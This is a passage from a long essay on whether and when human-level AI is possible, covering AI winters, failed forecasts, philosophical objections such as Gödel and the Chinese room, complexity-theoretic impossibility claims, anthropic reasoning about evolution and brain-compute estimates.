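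Publicity could inflate a claim without anyone lying. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program as not yet fully debugged but good in the opening. The next year Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a philosophy conference that machines could answer a master with textbook moves until some point in the middle game. The philosopher Michael Scriven also said there that machines already played a good game. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old in 1960.

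In 1984, at the height of the expert systems boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on what would happen if expectations were too high. The transcript was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott opened with a worst case in which, within five years, the government's autonomous vehicles would fail to roll, Japan's Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would collapse and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", but he thought neither this nor a milder version was likely.

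Roger Schank of Yale was more worried because large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had little training. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to the Defense Department when the groups produced little. He also admitted that when a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had replied that he thought he could do it in ten years. He now thought that 50 years might not be enough.

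John McDermott, who had written R1, doubted the premise and argued that customers who got a system less useful than they had hoped, but still useful, would learn from this and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected the government to sustain its funding and probably increase it. But the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, partly because ordinary workstations had caught up with them, and in 1988 DARPA's main AI programme stopped new spending in the field. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

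An AI winter therefore depends partly on how funders react to the gap between promises and results, so it can come even while some of the technology works, as R1 did. The field doesn't always shrink during a winter. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978, during what people usually call the first winter.

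Financial pressure is a good reason to discount a date in a grant proposal, but it explains Simon's forecasts much less well, since he announced them in an after-dinner speech and still defended them forty years later. After the mid-1970s, researchers were probably under pressure to avoid bold dates, because they had learned that such dates could embarrass them. Their silence about human-level AI in those years is therefore weak evidence that they thought it was far away.

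### Does past failure predict future failure?

Earlier forecasts of human-level AI failed, and many people conclude that the present ones will fail too. Mitchell made the related prediction in 2021 that the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue, but no new winter had come by late 2026.

The number of failed forecasts doesn't show whether human-level AI is near or distant. A forecaster who announced every year from 1960 that it was 20 years away would be right in 2010 if it arrived in 2030, and right in 2110 if it arrived in 2130. In both cases, the 46 forecasts made from 1960 to 2005 would all have missed by December 2026. Any forecast that comes due before the invention arrives is a miss, so we should expect an unbroken run of misses right up to the first success.

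The record supports giving less weight to a forecaster's confidence. If people say "20 years" whatever the truth is, their forecast is almost no evidence, and we should go back to what we would have believed without it rather than believe the opposite.

The missed forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems rather than general reasoning, so most of the famous misses come from a handful of people between 1957 and 1970, several of whom were wrong more than once. They worked on similar programs and shared many assumptions, so their misses are closer to one shared mistake than to a dozen independent ones.

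Pessimists have a poor record too. Bar-Hillel said that no imaginable program could interpret his sentence about the pen, Dreyfus thought that digital computers were the wrong machines, and most recent forecasters have expected too little progress. Anyone who dismisses optimists because of their record should dismiss pessimists too.

The causes of the failures are more useful than their number. In 1965 Dreyfus had hardly any failures to count, since Simon's deadline was still two years off. He reached his conclusion by looking at how the programs worked and asking why they did well on small problems. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had spent a few hours with them in those years, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours of study. He admits that he can't be sure, because he knows how it turned out.

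The same approach works for a present forecast. Some causes of the old errors apply much less to systems that learn from examples, because nobody has to write down what an expert knows, and one system can attempt thousands of tasks. Other causes remain. Human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can practise predicting it, and forecasters still disagree about whether it needs only more effort or also a new idea.

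## Does human intelligence prove that machine reasoning is possible?

The missed forecasts are poor evidence about whether human-level AI is possible at all. The usual reason for thinking it possible is that people already reason. Set out step by step, the argument from human intelligence is this:

1. People can reason about any subject.
2. They do it with their brains, and brains are physical systems.
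3. If one physical system does something, people could in principle build another that does it too.
4. So people could in principle build a machine that reasons about any subject.

Hardly anyone denies that people reason. They often do it badly, but human-level AI only has to match them. The ordinary view in science is that people reason with a physical organ, the brain. A stroke, an anaesthetic or enough alcohol can impair a person's reasoning, and no one has found a brain process that breaks the laws of physics.

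The third premise is much vaguer. "Another physical system" could mean a digital computer or any device at all, even one made of living cells. The philosopher Richard Heck (2013), answering a question on a website, pointed out that a physical brain need not be any kind of computer. "In principle" is also vague, because it could cover anything the laws of physics allow, including a second Sun, which nobody can build. But physicists can fuse hydrogen with magnets or lasers in machines that look nothing like the Sun, so people can sometimes reproduce what a system does without copying it.

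### Shannon's two provisos

Shannon stated the version for digital computers at a 1961 panel discussion, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. He started from Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other machine. If the brain is a machine, then a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. Shannon added that a computer usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another machine. He thought a second proviso was more important: a computer can imitate a machine only if somebody can describe that machine exactly, and nobody could describe the brain's circuits or even how its individual parts work.

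Speed has become less of an obstacle. By one estimate that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 Samsung smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, the computer Minsky was defending at that panel. But faster hardware doesn't supply the missing description. In 1963 Shannon wrote that the brain had ten billion nerve cells (the current estimate is 86 billion), while the largest simulated networks had a few thousand. He added that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them.

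Shannon could therefore accept the argument and still think that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The argument is no help in deciding between them, because it does not show how much of the description was missing.

### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a version that names a route. The route is emulation, which here means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

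1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. Things that might prevent AI include disasters, lack of interest and a deliberate decision to stop.

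Nearly all the risk is in step 2. Chalmers supported it partly by saying that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is Shannon's claim without the proviso about description. He also argued that biologists' understanding of living systems keeps improving, with no apparent limit. This is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation and doesn't yield a date. Chalmers himself noted that most neuroscientists seemed to find the published dates for brain emulation too optimistic. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

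Emulation has not come far since then. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Decades later, nobody had turned that map into a simulation that does everything the worm does. In October 2024 an international team called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and make it start to feed. This is progress in simulating a few circuits, but it falls well short of emulating a whole fly.

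The human brain is far larger. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and their images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times that volume, so the same method would produce roughly 1.7 billion terabytes. The map would still leave out much of what an emulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the person learns.

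Nobody had emulated a human brain by late 2026, and the most capable AI systems that year were not brain emulations. Chalmers's argument is therefore more useful as a reason to think human-level AI is possible than as a guide to how people will build it.

### The stronger claim about symbols

Many early researchers believed a much more specific claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon proposed in 1976 in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A physical symbol system is a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions. It can also change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can designate an object, which means that the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. For example, "the block is on the table" is such an expression in the program of a robot that moves blocks.

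The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon wrote that this goes far beyond the usual argument from physics, in which a universal machine can carry out any specified computation. They compared the hypothesis with the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, and accepted that evidence might prove it false.

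So a person can accept the argument from human intelligence and reject the hypothesis. Chalmers reads Dreyfus this way, as having denied that the brain follows rules about symbols but allowed that it may be a mechanical system.

The failures of symbolic AI are evidence against the hypothesis, at least as its supporters applied it. They expected to reach general intelligence by representing things as explicit symbols and searching among them, but neither the General Problem Solver nor Cyc came close. These failures don't weaken the argument from human intelligence, because they concern one way of building a reasoner, and the argument starts from the fact that brains reason.

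Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system covers every general-purpose computer. A neural network that reached general intelligence on an ordinary computer would therefore, strictly speaking, confirm their claim that such systems are sufficient for general intelligence, even if nobody had written symbols for things like blocks and tables. Their claim that such systems are necessary is more open to doubt, because the brain may well contain nothing much like expressions made of symbols. Neuroscientists have not settled this.

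### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea in two books. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true.

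Lucas then argues that no machine reasons exactly as he does. Whatever a particular machine can prove makes up a formal system, so he can construct the Gödel sentence for it. He says he can see that the sentence is true, but the machine can't prove it. He concludes that he is not that machine, and that the same argument applies to any other.

The weak point is "I can see that the sentence is true". I can see it only if I know that the system never proves a falsehood. Otherwise I can show only that *if* the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. A program that matched a mathematician's whole reasoning would be enormous, and nobody could be sure that it was consistent. And people are not consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published a system of axioms that seemed obvious to him, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction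 in it.

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, also used Gödel's theorem against AI in 1961. Muehlhauser raises a simpler objection to his argument, asking why machines couldn't be intelligent without violating the theorem if brains can.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have refuted the argument only for digital computers. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he regards them as physical. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build a device that uses the same processes. Heck, who thinks that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments are no good, also points out that they do not imply that the mind is in any way non-physical.

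### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published another objection in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the ones the book prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does just what he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

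Philosophers still argue about Searle's Chinese room. A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the book, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Whether a machine can reason as well as people do doesn't depend on this dispute, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are good and denies only that there is understanding behind them. A proof, for example, is valid whether or not the prover understands it. Chalmers handles the objection in the same way, by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour.

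Searle also accepted that brains are machines. He thought they understand because of their particular biology, and that a device that duplicated the relevant biological powers would understand too. His objection is therefore not a reason to reject the general argument from human intelligence.

### Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model a brain

More recently, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued in a book and a short sequel that human-level AI is impossible. They accept that brains are physical and that reasoning is what brains do, but they deny that people could ever build an equivalent. In the sequel, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), they call themselves strict materialists. They argue that computers run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain.

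Their reason is that the brain is a complex system. Its parts depend on one another, a constant flow of energy keeps it out of equilibrium, its behaviour depends on context, and it has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast this with systems whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Their argument relies most on one property of complex systems, non-ergodicity.

A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die a thousand times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling a thousand dice once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. Someone who starts with 100 ends the first round with 150 or 60, which averages 105, so the average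 wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together turn 100 into 90, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

The gap grows over time. After 100 rounds the average across all possible players is about 13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.52 units left. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead. A few players with very lucky runs account for almost all of the average, so it is a poor guide to any one player's result.

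Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning system minimises its average error on a set of training examples, and the theory predicts good results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as those examples. They argue that in a changing world new cases always come from a different distribution, so excellent training results do not guarantee future performance, and no sample of past human behaviour can be adequate.

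But the gamble is easy to model. Anyone who knows the two multipliers can calculate the average, the typical result and the share of players who end up ahead. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith admit that their simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, so their argument depends on a further claim, that real systems change in ways no model can capture.

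The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove failure, since the same argument would rule out brains. A child of ten has lived for fewer than 4,000 days, in one place and one period, and will have to deal with people, jobs and machines that did not exist when she was learning to talk. Even counting the past in which evolution shaped her brain, that is a limited sample from a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people cope. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But on their own materialist view, the brain is a finite physical system, so a changing world can't be what stops a machine from reasoning. Their remaining claim is that nobody will find out how brains do it, or find another way.

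They also make the testable prediction that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of text missing from their training material. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are already hard to reconcile with this, since no proofs of them existed to train on.

### Would physics let a computer simulate a brain?

Defenders of human-level AI often argue that a computer can simulate any physical system. This claim is easy to confuse with the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns only methods that a person could follow by rote. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle gives long division as an example of such a method. He and a computer can carry out exactly the same steps, but it doesn't follow that everything the brain does is like long division.

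In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in Scientific American that an ordinary computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. Whether the brain's behaviour is rule-governed in this sense is a question about physics. The physicist David Deutsch had proposed a general answer in 1985. His principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary computer cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a quantum computer that could.

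The argument is that a quantum computer could calculate a brain's later states from its present state as precisely as anyone wanted, because the brain is a finite physical system. The computer would apply the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), which describes how an isolated system changes over a time *t* in quantum mechanics. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the energy of all the particles and their interactions.

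Landgrebe and Smith first object that the principle is an unproven conjecture and that physics has good models only of artificial or highly idealised situations. Both points are fair, but they matter little here, because Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew the equations.

Their stronger objection is that nobody knows the equations or the starting point. Using the formula would require specifying H and the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. No such model exists, and nobody can make the measurements. This is Shannon's proviso about description, and it is convincing against a particle-by-particle simulation. It is much less convincing against human-level AI in general, since an engineer might be able to ignore nearly all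 of that detail, just as Deep Blue's designers built it without modelling a grandmaster's brain.

They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process and still couldn't forecast an open environment. This seems to me their weakest objection, because a living person also follows only one path and can't forecast an open environment either. A simulation that did as well as the person would be human-level AI.

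### What kind of impossibility?

William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, examines the first version of Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He notes that saying mathematics "cannot" model complex systems may mean that no known mathematics can, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger meaning and compare their result to Turing's proof that some problems have no algorithm. But Turing derived a contradiction from assuming that such an algorithm exists, while Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction. Most of their evidence concerns existing methods, including detailed accounts of AI projects that they expect to fail.

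Landgrebe and Smith do consider future mathematics in the book. They write that the mathematics needed would take discoveries greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled such a revolution out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also found that a textbook on complex systems cited by Landgrebe and Smith states that such systems are algorithmic. In the 2026 sequel, they claim a mathematical impossibility but still don't show that future mathematics couldn't overcome it, writing only that they do not think the human mind is capable of such mathematics.

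Rapaport's other main criticism is that they ask for too much. They assume that building human-level intelligence requires emulating the human brain, and that the emulation must predict the brain's behaviour almost exactly. But a self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers is useful even if it isn't as reliable as a mathematical proof. People also act on partial models of the world, misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies. Rapaport suggests that partial models may even be necessary, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act.

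Prediction is the wrong requirement for machine reasoning. A weather model can't predict which storms will occur two months from now, but it can produce storms that behave like real ones. Similarly, a machine could hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said. Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that no one will ever predict a brain in detail, but their argument also assumes that reasoning depends on such detail, which they have not shown.

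### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer the mathematical proof that Rapaport found missing. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they don't dispute that a reasoning machine is possible in principle. But they claim that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no computer could finish.

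"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including one that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves as a person might. The standard is very low, because the program only has to do slightly better than guessing. If one in ten of the possible responses to a situation would be human-like, guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time. She also doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries.

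The proof connects her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of 0s and 1s with a single 0 or 1. The solver must decide whether a short, fast program can predict the single digit perfectly from the string or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and is promised that one of these is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation.

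Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Give the method examples from the puzzle, as if they were situations and human responses.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

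All these steps are fast, so the puzzle would have a fast solution, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Therefore, no such learning method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations. In their view, a system that seems human-like has not been tested strictly enough. They also reject learning separate abilities one at a time as a way around this, because a fast way of joining them would again solve the intractable problem.

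*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in step 1. The puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns unlike any human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on them completely. The contradiction therefore arises only for a method that learns every such pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed patterns are too hard to learn.

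Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured set of patterns. For example, people who play chess nearly always make legal moves, and people who write sentences mostly follow grammar. The proof uses no facts about people. Guerzhoy shows this by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. By the same reasoning, even the simpler task of telling dark pictures from light ones would be intractable.

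A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case does not show that any particular case is hard. Satisfiability is NP-complete, for example, yet solvers routinely handle very large formulas. Learning methods also have built-in preferences for some patterns over others, which Guerzhoy calls inductive biases. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to images, and a design suited to human behaviour may also exist.

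To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is too hard to learn. People can carry out calculations whose results are deliberately hard to predict, such as those used for secret codes, but they do so with pen and paper or a computer, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps or the program has a much easier task. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour. He shows only that the question is still open. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is correct as a statement about learning arbitrary patterns.

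Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also replies by pointing to the existence of people. If the Earth is a physical system, then a physical process on it produced beings with human-level language. Anyone who holds that no physical process could feasibly do this must believe either that problems most computer scientists consider intractable are tractable, or that an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Such an event might seem ordinary to us only because otherwise nobody would exist to notice it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that the problems are intractable than to believe in such an accident.

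Someone can avoid both by accepting that producing human-level language is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept this and keep their theorem, since evolution did not work by learning from examples of human behaviour. But they would then have to allow that engineers might also find a method their theorem does not cover.

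## Do the brain and evolution show how hard the problem is?

Human intelligence evolved, so there is at least one way to produce it. That is weak evidence of how long engineers will need to find one. People had watched birds fly for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Researchers have tried to estimate the difficulty, or even a date, from the history of evolution and the amount of calculation a brain does.

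### Birds and flight

The comparison with flight comes from Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and aeroplanes far surpassed them within a few decades of being invented. Moravec thought intelligent animals should give us the same confidence about machines. He argued that evolution, like an engineer, can only build complicated things in stages out of simpler parts, because searching all the combinations at once would take far too long. He concluded that designing something as good as what evolution produced is "not an impossibly difficult task".

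He compared AI to flight, which is very hard without a light and powerful engine, but with enough power "a shingle will fly". He thought the computers of 1976 were about a million times too slow for AI, and that researchers were wasting their effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* also uses the comparison with flight, against people who think the brain is too mysterious to match. A doubter could have said that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or steered without crashing, yet aeroplanes flew anyway. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we must understand the brain before we can match it, but it helps predict dates only if computing power does for intelligence what engine power did for flight, which is disputed. McCarthy, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), replied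 that the field's ideas at the time might be inadequate even with a billion times the processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

### The argument in steps

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out what an argument from evolution has to assume:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
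3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Step 3 has some appeal because engineers can plan and evolution has no foresight, as Chalmers also argued. People have built supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, which evolution never did. But confidence in engineers needs separate evidence, and anyone with enough of that evidence doesn't need the example of evolution.

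Step 2 looks safe, but it doesn't follow from step 1.

### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. On the easy one, human-level intelligence evolves on nine in ten planets with life, and on the hard one, it evolves on one in a billion. Someone might treat Earth as a random planet with life and conclude that, because intelligence evolved here, the easy hypothesis is 900 million times as likely as the hard one.

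The mistake is to treat Earth as a random planet with life. Nobody lives on the planets without intelligence to look around and report that it failed to evolve. On every planet where somebody asks the question, the answer is that intelligence evolved, so the chance of that answer is 1 on either hypothesis. Bayes's rule then gives the easy hypothesis a probability of

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

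which is where it started. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where there are observers to see it.

Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* offer a useful contrast between sonar and intelligence. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but a civilisation can exist without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. Suppose sonar evolves on either 90 per cent or 1 per cent of planets, and we start out thinking the two equally likely. Finding it on Earth raises the probability of the 90 per cent hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.455, or about 99 per cent. We can't draw the same conclusion in this way about intelligence, or about anything else our ancestors needed, such as nerve cells or life itself.

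### Two rules for reasoning about observers

This calculation relies on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers who actually exist, such as all civilisations. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist.

Imagine that a fair coin decides how many people exist. Heads puts ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and tails puts a thousand in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later see its number.

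| Rule | Chance of tails before you see the number | Chance of tails if the number is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| With self-indication | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Self-sampling starts with even odds. Learning that you have a low number then counts heavily against tails, because only 1 per cent of the people in the larger group have one. Self-indication starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of tails, because a hundred times as many people would be in your position, and learning that you have a low number brings the odds back to even.

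On the self-indication assumption, the easy hypothesis regains its 900-million-to-one advantage because it implies 900 million times as many civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom consider a far more extreme hard case, in which intelligence arises on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who uses self-indication would remain almost as confident in the easy hypothesis even after seeing evidence that favoured this hard case by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom add that the argument has limits, because intelligence arrived late on Earth and we see no aliens, and both facts count against intelligence being extremely common.

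But the same rule implies that anyone who thinks there is the slightest chance of a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain that we live in one. A rule that produces near-certainty almost regardless of the evidence is a poor basis for optimism about AI. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, so the rest of the evolutionary argument has to rely on details of Earth's history.

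### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Observers are bound to find brains among their own ancestors, but not clever animals on distant branches of the family tree. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It probes the bowl, retreats to its lair several times, then comes out, pulls the cork and eats the lobster. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, are another case. One called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

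If getting from a worm's abilities to a crow's took a one-in-a-billion accident, it is very unlikely to have happened several times on one planet. But evolution may still have needed extreme luck before or after that stage. Nerve cells evolved only once, before these lines split. The common ancestor may also have had some hidden advantage that all its descendants share, just as animals whose eyes evolved separately all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence of later luck than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

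The early steps of evolution matter least to an engineer, because nobody has to invent cells to program a computer. The step from crow to human reasoning matters more, but studying animals gives us the least evidence about it.

The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence is not very easy to evolve. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through. If intelligence were very easy to evolve, it would probably have appeared much sooner. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter went further, arguing that intelligence is probably rare. He saw no reason why the typical time for it to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so he thought that time was more likely to be much shorter or much longer. Because people appeared so late, he concluded that it is probably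 much longer, which would make intelligence rare.

The economist Robin Hanson used an example about locks to explain how much the dates can reveal. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. In their cases, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both have opened within a fraction of an hour, so we can't use the times to work out which lock was harder. The hard locks also tend to take about the same time as each other, and about that much time tends to be left at the end.

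For Earth, this means that if people needed *n* hard steps to evolve, each with an expected wait longer than the planet's habitable life, the chance of finishing within the first four-fifths of that life is about 0.8ⁿ. That is 21 per cent for seven steps, 1 per cent for 20 and about one in five billion for 100, so we can be fairly confident that evolution did not need dozens of hard steps. It is also very unlikely that two hard steps occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. Both results assume that each step had a constant chance of happening and that the Sun, rather than some earlier disaster, would have ended the Earth's habitable period. Neither is evidence against a single astronomically improbable step, which would leave the same dates.

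### Replaying evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more direct plan, which is to let programs vary, keep the best and repeat until one is intelligent. They asked how fast a computer would have to be to do as much of this in one year as evolution did in a billion. Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications of two numbers) in a second. Their figures were:

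- **Neurons alive at any time:** 10²⁵. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons makes 10²⁴. Other animals might add a factor of ten. People before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them, which is negligible.
- **Cost of simulating one neuron:** from about 1 FLOP/s, for rough models that treat neurons in groups, to about 10¹⁰ for very detailed ones.
- **Speed-up:** 10⁹, to fit a billion years into one.

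Multiplying these gives 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but 10³¹ would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, a thousand times less than the least demanding model they mention. Their conclusion that a century of growth in computing would not be enough also fits 10³⁴ better. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and at their growth rate of a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century would bring that to about 10³¹.

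They expected engineers to need much less than this, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of natural selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. But they could not say whether avoiding this waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If it saved 25, a phone could run the least demanding version, while at 5 no existing computer could come close. Simulating the animals' surroundings would take more computation, and if intelligence was a rare accident, the programmers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets. The calculation is therefore of little use for setting a date.

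### How much does a brain calculate?

The other approach is to estimate how much computing power would match a brain, regardless of how brains arose. In 1976 Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, about half the current estimate, and that each could switch on or off a thousand times a second. That makes 4 × 10¹³ switches a second, more than a million times what the standard AI computer of the day could do.

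Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) started instead from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴.

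Moravec's estimate for the brain assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per unit volume as the retina. He checked it against Deep Blue, which played chess at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so he could have said much the same about a tenth or a hundredth.

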